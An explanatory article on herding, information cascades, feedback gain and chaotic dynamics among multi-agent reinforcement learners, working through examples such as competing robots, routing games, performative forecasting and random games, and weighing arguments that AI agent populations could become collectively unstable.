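# Herding and amplification among learning agents: does multi-agent reinforcement learning point to collective instability?

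## What do herding, amplification and instability mean when agents learn from one another?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the study of several programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in the same environment at the same time. They might be trading algorithms, route planners or bidders in an advertising auction. Each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do, and the others are changing their behaviour too, so a group can act in ways that nobody would predict from watching one member. Often the group settles down, but sometimes it swings between extremes, gets stuck on a poor choice, or amplifies a small disturbance. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have studied these effects for decades, mostly in small mathematical games. As companies deploy large numbers of AI agents, it has become more urgent to know whether a population of agents could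 be unstable even if each one behaves well when tested alone.

### Two robots and two chargers

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. In Q-learning, one of the simplest RL methods, the agent estimates how much reward each action brings and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. After each action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward it received, and the learning rate sets how far. At a learning rate of 0.5, an estimate of 0.6 followed by a reward of 1 becomes 0.8, and a second reward of 1 takes it to 0.9. The agent also explores, which means it occasionally tries an action that does not currently look best in order to learn about it.

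Suppose two such agents each steer a delivery robot in a depot with two chargers, A and B. A robot that has a charger to itself earns a reward of 1, but two robots at the same charger block each other and earn nothing. Both agents start with an estimate of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, learn at a rate of 0.5, and never explore. On the first night both robots go to A and earn nothing, so both estimates for A drop to 0.3. B now looks better, so on the second night both go to B, earn nothing again, and the estimates for B drop to 0.25. On the third night they return to A, and they keep switching together for ever. The estimates shrink towards zero, even though either charger would give a reward of 1 on any night when only one robot used it.

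An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The depot does have good equilibria, in which one robot always goes to A and the other always goes to B. One chance exploration is enough to reach one. If one robot explores on the third night and goes to B while the other goes to A, both earn 1, their estimates start to differ, and each returns to its own charger from then on.

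A lone robot can learn the value of charger A from experience because that value is fixed. With two robots, the value depends on the other robot's policy, which changes as that robot learns. Each robot therefore faces an environment that keeps changing, a problem called non-stationarity. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a single Q-learner is sure to reach the best policy under modest conditions, whereas several Q-learners whose interests partly conflict can cycle without ever converging.

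The robots swung endlessly only because they started with identical estimates, moved at the same moment and never explored. For AI agents in general, the question is likewise how far such conditions can be relaxed before the swings disappear.

### The argument for concern

Hammond and his co-authors wrote their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems. Their argument under the heading "destabilising dynamics" can be summarised as four premises.

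1. Advanced AI agents adapt to one another. Their policies are themselves variables that change over time, under the control of learning rules and settings such as the learning rate.
2. Mutual adaptation forms feedback loops. One agent's action alters the environment of the others, and their reactions come back to alter its own next action.
3. Some of these loops amplify.
4. Fast loops outrun human correction. Competition favours agents that act much faster than the people who oversee them, so when a loop runs away nobody can step in soon enough.

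If all four hold, a population of agents can do damage that no test of a single agent would reveal.

The first two premises are hard to dispute wherever agents keep learning, or at least keep reacting to what they read, after release. The argument depends mostly on the third. A feedback loop, as Hammond and colleagues define it, can either amplify or dampen, so the presence of loops does not by itself show that a system is unstable. They list what can happen when a loop does not die out: limit cycles, in which a pattern repeats forever; chaos, in which motion follows fixed rules but never settles or repeats, and tiny initial differences grow large; and abrupt changes in collective behaviour after a small change in some setting, such as how much the agents explore. They also grant that a cycle is not necessarily risky, but it does harm when designers counted on the system settling. Their example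 is the second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid so that honest bidding is everyone's best strategy. They cite work by Paes Leme and others in which automated bidders kept adjusting to one another and failed to converge on their true values, so the auction no longer produced the honest bidding it was designed for.

Their main illustration of the fourth premise is the 2010 flash crash, a plunge in US share prices that was over within minutes. The crash is a fair illustration of speed, but speed is separate from instability. A slow loop with the same tendency to run away would leave time for someone to switch it off.

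The February 2025 study reported no known cases of chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the day, and noted that researchers had mostly studied small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the study, *New Report*, added that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged. Mathematicians define chaos strictly only for systems without randomness, while real learning agents act partly at random, so the study's research agenda includes finding out how far the chaos of idealised models carries over. At that point, the argument was a forecast based on mathematics and supported by a few historical analogies.

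### Four ways of moving together

Suppose a hundred purchasing agents, each working for a different firm, all drop the same supplier on the same morning. At least four different things could explain this.

The agents may have copied one another, with a few leaving the supplier and the rest treating those departures as evidence that it was bad. Or they may have reacted to a shared cause: all hundred run on the same language model, which misread one news item, and no agent responded to the others. A third possibility is a run, in which the supplier would go bankrupt if enough customers left and the last ones out would lose their deposits, so each agent had reason to leave because others were leaving. A fourth is overshoot, in which the supplier was slightly overloaded, every agent switched to its rival at once, and the rival is now far more overloaded than the first supplier ever was.

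Economists use "herding" for several of these, as *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes. The term is most useful when it means that agents act alike because each responds to what the others do, not merely because all saw the same thing. Copying is the simplest form. Agents in a bank run also respond to one another, but they do so for the payoff and need not learn anything from each other. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) lists payoffs that rise with the number of adopters as one explanation of conformity, along with penalties for deviants, a taste for conformity, and communication. For a reinforcement learner, the penalties and the taste for conformity are also part of the payoff, because both are terms in the reward.

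Unlike the others, a shared cause requires no interaction between agents. The usual source is monoculture, in which many agents are built on the same model, data or method. Monoculture is dangerous because adding agents doesn't average out an error they all share. Going from a hundred agents to ten thousand cuts the typical size of the group's average independent error tenfold but leaves a common error unchanged. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a version of this for agents on one foundation model, showing that the common part of the risk remains however large the fleet grows.

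Observation alone will often fail to tell these apart. Nagaraj and Lee, both at the US Federal Reserve, warn that a supervisor who tries to separate interaction from hidden common exposure will face the identification problem that the economist Charles Manski analysed in 1993. When every member of a group resembles the group average, the resemblance alone does not show whether the members follow the average or share what drives it. With software, however, one can rerun each purchasing agent on the same morning's news while replacing everything the other ninety-nine did, including its effect on queues and prices, with a recording from an ordinary day. If the agents still leave together, the cause is shared, but if the joint movement stops, they were responding to one another. To find out why, one can then vary how many others leave and measure how that changes the reward of an agent that leaves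 with them.

| Kind of movement | Others replaced by a recording | Reward for joining as more join | Usual course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Movement stops | No change | Stays put, but a little new public evidence can turn it |
| Shared cause | Movement continues | Makes no difference | Lasts as long as the cause |
| Run | Movement stops | Rises | Goes to the extreme and hardens |
| Overshoot | Movement stops | Falls | Reverses, perhaps repeatedly |

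The last column helps when nobody can rerun the agents. Conformity based on payoffs or penalties grows more robust the longer it lasts, as Bikhchandani and colleagues observed, whereas a herd based on inference stays easy to dislodge. Real cases mix the kinds. The two robots overshot, and they moved in perfect step because of a shared cause, their identical starting estimates. Hammond and colleagues worry about the same combination in cases where a few frontier models underlie a vast number of seemingly diverse agents, which all read similar signals and react in the same way at the same moment.

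### The information cascade

People who copy one another can all make the wrong choice even when each of them reasons perfectly. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagined a hundred people choosing, one after another, between two neighbouring restaurants. General opinion favours A by 51 to 49. Each person also has a private hint, all equally reliable, and 99 of the hints favour B. The one person with a hint for A happens to choose first and picks A. The second person infers that hint, which cancels out her own hint for B, so she follows general opinion and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred end up eating at A, although their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better. Each person who follows the herd withholds a useful hint from those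 who choose later, a harm to others that Banerjee calls the "herd externality".

This is an information cascade, in which agents ignore their own evidence because earlier choices seem to outweigh it. A version with no initial favourite shows how often the herd is wrong. In this version, each private signal is right two times in three, and an agent whose evidence is exactly balanced follows its own signal.

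The first agent follows its signal. The second does too, because a signal that contradicts the first choice only balances the evidence, so both choices reveal what the agents saw. If both choose A, the third agent also chooses A, since the odds still favor A by 2 to 1 even if its own signal is for B. Its choice therefore reveals nothing about its signal, which leaves the fourth agent and everyone after it in the same position. If the first two disagree, their signals cancel and the third agent is in the same position as the first, so a herd forms as soon as one option leads by two choices.

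In each pair of agents, both are right with probability 4/9, both are wrong with probability 1/9, and they split with probability 4/9, in which case the process starts again with the next pair. The herd is therefore wrong with probability (1/9) ÷ (4/9 + 1/9), or one time in five. It also forms quickly, since the chance that no cascade has begun after ten choices is (4/9)⁵, under 2 per cent.

The one-in-five chance of a wrong cascade depends on how agents break ties. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, gives the general formula. If signals are right with probability q, and an agent with balanced evidence follows its own signal with probability β, the chance of a wrong cascade is (1 − q)(1 − βq) / (1 − 2βq(1 − q)). With q = 2/3 and β = 1, this is 1/5. It rises to 2/7 if agents break ties with a coin toss (β = 1/2), the rule Bikhchandani and colleagues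 used in 1992.

This herd, wrong one time in five, still does better than an agent that acts on its own signal alone, which is wrong one time in three. But a simple majority of 101 pooled signals would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. The herd does worse than that because its agents see one another's choices instead of the evidence behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* explains that agents who can see one another's signals converge on the right answer, because each new signal still adds to the common pool.

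The size of a herd is therefore a poor guide to how well founded it is. After two matching choices, an onlooker should be 80 per cent confident in the leading option, and no more confident after a thousand more agents have followed. The order of signals also matters, since two signals for A followed by two for B produce a herd on A, and reversing the order produces a herd on B. Herds are fragile too. Publishing a single contrary signal cuts the odds on the leading option from 4:1 to 2:1. The next agent with a contrary signal of its own then has balanced evidence, follows its signal, and breaks the cascade.

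People in laboratory experiments herd less persistently than this. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 choices each, and in 297 of them somebody broke the cascade. In 84 per cent of breaks, that person held a signal that contradicted the herd, so the break gave later participants real information. When a herd reversed, it more often than not went from wrong to right. Consistent with this, Duffy et al. (2019) describe a meta-analysis which found that people tend to give their own information too much weight and other people's too little. This is a mistake for the individual, but it helps the group. Random deviations would not help in the same way, because they would not reveal what the deviating person had seen.

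Agents in the model also choose only once and never learn the outcome, whereas learning agents usually get feedback on their choices. A reinforcement learner that repeatedly goes to restaurant A and eats badly has evidence against A that no predecessor's choice can cancel. But it has no evidence about B unless some agent explores by trying it.

### Gain

In a cascade, the group settles on one option. Other groups keep adjusting round after round, and their behavior depends largely on the gain, g, which is the group's next deviation from equilibrium divided by its present deviation. If g stays constant, the deviation after n rounds is gⁿ times the initial deviation.

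Suppose a hundred agents share two servers, the equilibrium is fifty on each, and sixty turn up at the first server, a deviation of 10. With a gain of 0.5, the next deviations are 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and the group settles smoothly. (Fractions of an agent make sense as averages.) With a gain of −0.5, they are −5, 2.5 and −1.25, so the more crowded server changes every round but the swings shrink. With a gain of −1.5, they are −15, 22.5 and −33.75, and the swings grow. With a gain of 1.5, they are 15, 22.5 and 33.75, and the deviation keeps growing in one direction. The group therefore returns to equilibrium when the gain is between −1 and 1, and it swings from side to side when the gain is negative. The two robots were exactly on the border, with a gain of −1, since charger A alternated between one robot too many and one too few.

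Copying and runs raise the gain, because agents joining a crowd draw in others. Overshoot makes the gain negative. A shared cause need not affect the gain. It acts as a large outside shock because it moves every agent at once.

Gain describes what happens close to an equilibrium. If its absolute value is above 1, the group will leave the equilibrium, but we cannot tell from the gain where the group will end up. Swings among a hundred agents cannot grow forever, and they may settle into a limit cycle or become chaotic.

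Suppose a lasting change, such as a discount, would by itself draw one extra agent to the first server in every round. Each round's deviation is then 1 plus the gain g times the previous round's deviation, and it settles at 1/(1 − g). A gain of 0.5 doubles the effect of the change, a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and a gain of −0.5 reduces it to two thirds. The formula holds only for gains between −1 and 1, because outside that range the deviation never settles.

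This separates amplification from instability, which are often confused. A group amplifies a lasting disturbance if its final response is larger than the disturbance. A group with a gain of 0.9 amplifies a lasting disturbance tenfold but is still stable, although it takes 22 rounds to work off nine tenths of a passing one. A group with a gain of −0.9 takes just as long and swings back and forth as it recovers, but it roughly halves a lasting disturbance.

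Nagaraj and Lee derive the same multiplier for fleets of AI agents. In their model, the harm an agent does is the sum of a common shock, a shock of its own, and a fraction λ of the average harm its peers do. The fleet's average harm is then 1/(1 − λ) times what it would be without the response to peers, so λ = 0.5 doubles it. If there is no common shock and the agents' own shocks are independent, those shocks average out before the multiplier applies. A large fleet then does more harm on average than it would without the response to peers, but the amount is no less predictable. They write that anyone who considers interaction between agents a systemic risk in itself must explain what the interaction amplifies.

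The paper offers one such account, in which agents respond more strongly to one another under stress. If responsiveness rises from 0.2 on calm days to 0.6 on disorderly ones, for example, the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 2.5. The whole fleet's harm then doubles on the same day, even if every agent runs on a different model and suffers only independent shocks. This result assumes that stress reaches all the agents together, so the shared cause is in their surroundings rather than in a common model. The paper describes all its parameters as illustrative, and nobody has yet measured how strongly deployed agents respond to one another or whether they respond more strongly under stress.

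## Why can learners that all chase the better option overshoot?

When the gain is below −1, a group corrects each imbalance by creating a larger one on the other side. This can happen when learners simply move towards whichever option did better last time, even if they are not badly designed. The standard example is a choice between two roads.

### Two roads

Suppose N drivers travel from a suburb to a city each morning. A share x takes road one and the rest take road two. The travel time on each road is proportional to the number of cars on it, so it is αNx on road one and βN(1 − x) on road two, where α and β are the travel time each car adds to its road. The two times are equal when x is b = β/(α + β). This is the equilibrium, and in this model it also gives the lowest total travel time. If the roads are identical, b is 1/2.

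Game theorists call this a congestion game, and such games are considered easy to learn. Each has a potential, a single number that falls whenever one driver switches to a faster road, so drivers who switch a few at a time steadily lower the potential until they reach equilibrium. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when all the drivers adjust at once and the size of their adjustments never shrinks.

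Their drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a widely used learning rule in computer science. Each driver keeps a weight for each road and chooses a road with probability proportional to its weight. After each trip, the driver sees both travel times, as if from a traffic report, and multiplies each road's weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's travel time, where ε is the learning rate. At ε = 0.1, a road that took 2 minutes keeps 81 per cent of its weight, and a road that took 5 minutes keeps 59 per cent. All drivers start with the same weights, and there are so many of them that the share on road one equals each driver's probability of choosing it.

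The update is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the share on road one divided by the share on road two. The new odds are the old odds times (1 − ε) raised to the difference between the two travel times:

x′/(1 − x′) = x/(1 − x) × (1 − ε)^(αNx − βN(1 − x))

That difference equals (α + β)N(x − b). Writing a for (α + β)N ln(1/(1 − ε)) turns the last factor into exp(−a(x − b)), and solving for the new share gives

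x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

So a is the learning rate scaled up by total traffic and by the slopes of the costs. It measures how strongly the whole population reacts to a given imbalance.

### How strong a reaction is too strong?

Take logarithms, and each round simply subtracts a(x − b) from the log of the odds. Now suppose the share is off by a small amount d, so that x = b + d. The update subtracts a·d from the log-odds. Near the equilibrium, a change in the log-odds moves the share by b(1 − b) times as much, so the correction is worth a·b(1 − b)·d. The next deviation is what remains of d after that correction, which makes the gain

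g = 1 − a·b(1 − b)

In the gain, 1 − a·b(1 − b), the 1 represents habit, because the deviation would stay the same if no driver changed anything. The term a·b(1 − b) is the drivers' combined correction. It exactly cancels the deviation when it equals 1. When it exceeds 2, the gain is below −1 and the group no longer settles.

For identical roads the limit is a = 8. These are the shares on road one when 60 per cent of drivers start there:

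| a | Gain | Share on road one, round by round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 60%, 55%, 53%, 51% |
| 4 | 0 | 60%, 50.1%, 50.0% |
| 6 | −0.5 | 60%, 45%, 52%, 49%, 51% |
| 12 | −2 | 60%, 31%, 81%, 9%, 93%, 7%, 93% |

With a = 12, the odds start at 1.5 and the first update multiplies them by exp(−1.2), or about 0.30. The new odds are 0.45, a share of 31 per cent. The share has gone from 10 points above 50 per cent to 19 points below it, close to the doubling expected from the gain. The swings stop growing at about 93 and 7 per cent because the same proportional change in the odds moves the share less when it is near 0 or 100 per cent. Going from 93 to 99 per cent takes about as large a proportional change as going from 50 to 88. The population then alternates between the two values for ever, which is called a limit cycle.

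Each driver sees that road one was slow and becomes more likely to take road two, which would be a sound decision if the others didn't change their behaviour. But they all see the same travel times and shift in the same direction, so their combined correction is far too large.

In this model, the gain determines whether the population settles. Chotibut and colleagues proved that with identical roads, it settles from every mixed starting point if a is at most 8. Above 8, it eventually alternates between two shares from all but a negligible set of starting points. For unequal roads, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues proved in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) that multiplicative weights reaches the equilibrium from any mixed starting point if the equilibrium is stable against small disturbances.

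### Unequal roads and chaos

The share can do worse than alternate between two values only when the roads are unequal. Suppose road one is the better road, with b = 0.7, so that the limit on a is 2/0.21, or about 9.5. As a rises past that limit, the share first alternates between two values, then repeats every four rounds, and after further doublings of this period stops repeating.

At a = 15, a population that starts with 20 per cent on road one goes to 99.8, 84, 39, 98, 47, 96, 34, 99, 59, 88 and 33 per cent in successive rounds. A second population that starts at 20.1 per cent follows almost the same path for a dozen rounds, but after nineteen rounds it has 56 per cent on road one and the first has 30. Piliouras and Yu (2022) simulated this map with these values for 100 rounds in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* and saw no sign of it settling.

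Simulations cannot establish chaos by themselves, because a path that looks irregular for 100 rounds may repeat after a million. The theorists proved Li–Yorke chaos, which requires a set of starting points too large to put in even an infinite list. The histories from any two of these points repeatedly come as close together as one likes, but also repeatedly move apart. Almost identical traffic on two mornings is therefore no evidence that traffic will be similar a month later.

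The proof starts from the fact that each round subtracts a(x − b) from the log-odds, so after three rounds the share is above its starting value exactly when the first three shares add up to less than 3b. With b = 0.7, the sum must be below 2.1. If the share starts at 0.9 and a is large, the drivers overreact and the next share is close to 0. The third share can be at most 1, so the total is below 2.1. At a = 20, the path runs 90, 14, 99.99 and 97 per cent. The share falls in the first round but is above its starting value after three. A theorem guarantees that any continuous rule on an interval which produces this pattern also has a starting point that returns to itself every third round, and Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a cycle of three implies chaos. With b = 0.5, the argument fails, as it should, because the sum would have to be below 1.5, and a start above one half followed by shares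 of nearly 0 and nearly 1 may exceed that.

Chotibut and colleagues proved chaos this way for every pair of unequal roads once a is large enough. They also proved positive topological entropy. If we label each morning "balanced", "road one too full" or "road two too full", the number of different label sequences the model can generate grows exponentially with their length.

### Which learners do the theorems cover?

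Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras had found the first examples, with two drivers, in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017). The drivers fell into a two-round cycle when the equilibrium was symmetric, and their behavior became chaotic in one asymmetric game with a high learning rate. Chotibut and colleagues showed that with three or more roads, chaos appears at high enough traffic even when all the roads are identical. It also appears when travel times rise as a power of traffic, and in games with a finite number of drivers. The proof for the finite case starts all the drivers with the same probabilities, just as the two depot robots started with the same estimates. Chotibut and colleagues defend this as legitimate for a negative result, which needs only one bad starting point, but they leave open how a finite group with varied starting points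 would behave.

Multiplicative weights belongs to a family of learners called follow-the-regularised-leader. These learners choose the mix of options that would have done best over all past rounds, with a penalty on extreme mixes, and each choice of penalty gives a different rule. Bielawski and colleagues proved that a large part of the family becomes chaotic on unequal roads when total traffic is high. They also found a rule whose gain at the equilibrium does not predict the chaos. At a = 3.25 and b = 0.61, this gain is about −0.98, so small disturbances die out, but the system is provably chaotic, and simulations that start further from the equilibrium never return to it. Checking only that a group recovers from a small disturbance would therefore miss the chaos in this system.

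Other details of the rule can matter as much as the learning rate. A linear variant of multiplicative weights, which multiplies a road's weight by one minus the product of the learning rate and the road's cost, converges in these games. This is less surprising given that the learning rate must be small enough to keep the multiplier positive, which already limits the reaction. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three models of learning that become identical when their steps are infinitely small. With steps of ordinary size, the models can behave in drastically different ways, even in symmetric games with two options. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, found that drivers who discount old outcomes can avoid chaos on two roads, though a group that avoids chaos may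 still cycle instead of settling.

One obvious remedy is to let agents adjust their own learning rates, which has worked well in games between two agents. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues tried this on the two roads in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (2023). Their drivers compare the roads' average performance so far. They take small steps when one road has clearly been better, to avoid overshooting, and larger steps when the roads look alike, to explore.

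The theorem is that chaos persists whenever the roads are unequal and the lowest learning rate the drivers may use is high enough. The drivers set their rate by comparing the roads' average performance. Even during violent swings the two roads perform equally well on average, so the drivers see little difference between them, and their rate climbs towards its maximum and stays there. In the long run they behave much like drivers with a fixed, high rate. This is a strong result against one natural scheme for adjusting the rate, and it extends to any scheme whose rate converges in the same orderly way to a high enough constant. It is not evidence against a scheme that cuts the rate sharply whenever the daily swings grow.

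Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues caution that the chaotic set in any theorem of this kind need not attract anything. A population may behave chaotically for a while and then fall into a regular cycle, or a chaotic pattern and a regular one may coexist for the same roads and rate. In one of their simulations, a start at 20 per cent led to chaos with adaptive rates and to a regular cycle with a fixed rate. Li–Yorke chaos therefore shows that unpredictable histories exist, but not that a typical population will follow one.

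### Competing forecasters

The same mathematics applies to forecasting as well as to road traffic. Suppose several hedge funds forecast a price and trade on their forecasts, which moves the price. Machine-learning researchers call such forecasts performative. In Piliouras and Yu's model, each fund has some influence on the outcome, which might represent the fund's capital, and L is the sum of these influences. The funds' combined forecasts push the outcome in the opposite direction, and each fund then corrects its forecast using a version of multiplicative weights.

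The model reduces to the two-road formula when there are two features to forecast from, a common learning rate η and identical starting forecasts. In the simulated example, a equals 20η(1 + L) and b is 0.7. A total influence L of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05 give a = 15, the irregular case above. Lowering the learning rate below about 0.032 returns the gain to the stable range.

Piliouras and Yu proved general versions of both results. If the funds' learning rates are similar enough to one another and small enough relative to the funds' influence, the forecasts converge to the equilibrium under mild technical conditions. But for any fixed learning rate that the funds share, some level of total influence makes the two-feature model chaotic. They also ran simulations in which the funds estimated their errors from only 10 or 100 samples each round. The stable cases stayed close to equilibrium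 and the erratic case stayed erratic, which suggests that the contrast does not depend on the absence of noise that the strict definition of chaos assumes.

### Do more agents bring chaos?

Papers in this field often describe their result as instability that grows with the population, which follows from the formula for a because a increases with the number of drivers. With identical roads, α + β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, a reaches 8 at about 800 drivers. Traffic settles below that number and alternates above it, even though the individual drivers are unchanged.

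But N enters the formula only through travel times. In the model, twice as many drivers on the same roads make every difference in travel time twice as large, and drivers with a fixed learning rate respond twice as hard. If the city widened its roads in step with its population, so that travel time depended on the share of drivers on a road and not on their number, α and β would fall as N rose and a would stay the same. Eight hundred drivers and eight million would then behave identically. Drivers who reduced their learning rate in proportion to 1/N would get the same result. The forecasting model makes the point even more plainly, because its chaos theorem holds for a single fund with enough influence. Splitting that fund into ten with the same combined influence changes nothing. (Games with randomly drawn payoffs are a separate matter, and there the number of players may count for more.)

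Chotibut and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that theorists usually divide all travel times by the longest possible one, which makes the guarantees for large groups look good. For New York, the unit is then the worst traffic jam the city could produce, so even a small value can mean a lot of waiting. This is a fair criticism of the guarantees, but it doesn't support the claim about group size, because drivers who react to relative times have a smaller a, whatever units a theorist uses.

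Their case against shrinking steps is better. A standard choice is to make the learning rate fall as one over the square root of the number of rounds. With 80,000 drivers on the identical roads above, a then drops below 8 only after about 100 million rounds. That is over 270,000 years of daily commuting, but a little more than three years for software that acts once a second. If traffic grows as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, the learning rate never falls fast enough to reduce a, and the chaos on unequal roads can last for ever.

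Bielawski and colleagues point to experiments in which people learn much faster than the guarantees allow, and argue that selfish agents will do the same because they care about the next few rounds. The designer of a software agent can choose a low learning rate, but the right value depends on how many other agents use the same resource and how fast they learn, which the designer may not know.

Differences among learners can reduce overshooting but don't always prevent it. If drivers learn at different rates but all split between the roads in the same proportion b, the gain depends on their average a. For example, if half the drivers in the population with a = 12 on identical roads stop learning while their traffic is evenly split, the average falls to 6, the gain falls to −0.5, and the swings die out. But *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski,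 Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) proves that chaos can occur in a large, diverse population with closely aligned interests, where everyone loses from the instability.

### Averages that settle while traffic does not

The long-run average share on road one converges to b exactly, whether the traffic settles, cycles or behaves chaotically. The log-odds after n rounds equal the starting log-odds minus a times the sum of all deviations from b so far. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the share always stays some minimum distance away from 0 and 1, so the log-odds are bounded, and so is the sum of deviations. The average deviation is that sum divided by the number of rounds, so it goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. In the irregular example with b = 0.7, the average of the starting share and the next ten is already 69.6 per cent.

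An engineer who looked only at monthly traffic counts would therefore think the system was in equilibrium. But when the identical roads alternate between 93 and 7 per cent of the traffic, 93 per cent of drivers are on the crowded road every morning. Averaged over drivers and days, travel time relative to the equilibrium is 1 + V/(b(1 − b)), where V is the average squared deviation of the share from b. Here that is 1.74, so the average trip takes 74 per cent longer than at equilibrium. As a grows, the figure approaches 2, the maximum for two identical roads.

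A driver who ignored the traffic report and took road one every day would meet heavy traffic one morning and an empty road the next, and would average exactly the equilibrium travel time. Drivers who keep learning do much worse, but they can't detect this from their weights, which record only that both roads have been equally slow on average. A driver who noticed the alternation could do better than both by always taking whichever road was slow yesterday. If enough drivers did that, the swings would shrink. The theorems apply to learners who react to past travel times without trying to predict what the other drivers will do next.

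## Does learning become less stable as the number of agents grows?

On the two roads, extra drivers caused instability only by making every difference in travel time larger. But that is just one game, and its incentives are simple because a road is always better when fewer drivers take it. To find out what usually happens, physicists and economists have generated many games at random and checked how often learners settle. Their best-known result is that learners settle less often as the number of players grows. Later work on networks found conditions under which a group of any size settles. The two results are compatible because they assume different things about how strongly the rest of the group affects each agent's reward.

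### Scores, memory and exploration

Most of the random-game studies use a learning rule called experience-weighted attraction. The economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced it, and it fits reasonably well with how people learn simple games. The player keeps a score, called an attraction, for each action. In the version these studies use, each round has three steps.

1. The player works out what each action would have earned on average against the others' current policies, including actions it did not take.
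2. It multiplies each old score by 1 − α and adds the new payoff. The number α is the memory loss. At α = 0 all past rounds count equally, and at α = 1 only the last one counts.
3. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × score). The number β is the intensity of choice. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the action with the highest score.

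Suppose two actions have scores of 5 and 4, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5. The player takes the first action 62 per cent of the time. If the next payoffs are 1 and 0, the scores become 5.5 and 3.6, and that share rises to 72 per cent.

The Q-learning in this literature differs only in its units. Unlike the depot robots, these learners update their estimates for every action in every round. With a learning rate of α, their estimates are α times the attractions. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(estimate/T), where T is the exploration rate, so the two rules behave identically when T = α/β. A short memory therefore has the same effect as a high exploration rate, because a player that forgets quickly never builds up a large gap between its attractions and keeps trying actions that look worse. The drivers on the two roads never forgot anything, so their T was zero.

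When α and β are both small, policies change smoothly, and for any given game T alone determines whether they settle.

### Two players with fifty moves each

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) studied a game between two players with 50 possible moves each. The game is a table of 2,500 cells, with a payoff for each player in every cell. They filled the table with normally distributed random numbers and kept it fixed while the players learned. They varied only one feature of the payoffs, the correlation Γ between what the two players earn in the same cell. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. At Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated, and at Γ = 1 both players earn the same payoff.

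The players settled when the game was close to zero-sum and their memories were short. With longer memories and less closely opposed payoffs, they fell into limit cycles or chaos. In the most irregular runs, a move was occasionally popular, but between these bursts its probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷². Total payoffs alternated between calm and turbulent periods, much as prices do in financial markets. The chaos involved so many independent variables that no player could have forecast its opponent's moves from any reasonable amount of past data. Galla and Farmer conjecture that, for this reason, no learning rule would succeed in some games.

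Experiments in which people played simple games suggest a T of about 0.03, which would put games that are not zero-sum in or near the chaotic region. But the comparison is rough, because the estimates varied widely between games and the players had only a few moves to choose from.

### Adding players

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended the method to p players, where each payoff depends on the combination of everyone's actions. In one example, three players had 20 actions each and moderately opposed payoffs. Depending on T, their policies showed a long, intricate limit cycle, low-dimensional chaos, or chaos in which the probability of an action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

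Larger games quickly become impossible to simulate, since ten players with ten actions each need a hundred billion random payoffs. Sanders and colleagues therefore ran simulations with up to five players and derived the rest mathematically for games with infinitely many actions. For unrelated payoffs, they found that learning settles on a unique point only if

T > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16 for a hundred. At T = 5, ten players settle and eleven do not. For large groups, nearly the same threshold applies to all games with opposed payoffs. Whatever the exploration rate, some number of players is too many, and in this sense the stable region shrinks to nothing.

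The square root comes from the way random influences add up. If every player strays slightly from the resting point, each of a player's p − 1 opponents shifts the payoffs of that player's actions by random amounts, some up and some down. These shifts partly cancel, so their combined size grows only as √(p − 1). The player's response is proportional to this combined shift divided by T, so the gain is roughly proportional to √(p − 1)/T. Exploration must therefore grow with the group to keep the gain below one.

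The simulations showed the same trend, but with five players and four actions each, learning settled over a wider range than the formula predicts. The threshold therefore overstates the risk of instability in small games.

In two-player zero-sum games, learning settles if there is any memory loss, and chaos appears only in the limit of perfect memory. With three or more players, Sanders and colleagues found chaos over a finite range of T. One reason is that players' payoffs become less opposed as the number of players grows. If the payoffs of p players always add up to zero, the correlation between any two players' payoffs is −1/(p − 1), which is −1 for two players, −0.5 for three and −0.1 for eleven. A three-player zero-sum game can even contain any two-player game, if the third player has no choices and receives the negative of the other two players' combined payoff.

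When players share interests (positive Γ) and explore little, they usually settle, but on one of many possible points depending on where they start, so they may get stuck with a poor convention. Adding players also widens the range of conditions where this happens. Chaos was rare in that range, although limit cycles were common when interests were only weakly shared, and some runs looked chaotic for a long time before suddenly settling.

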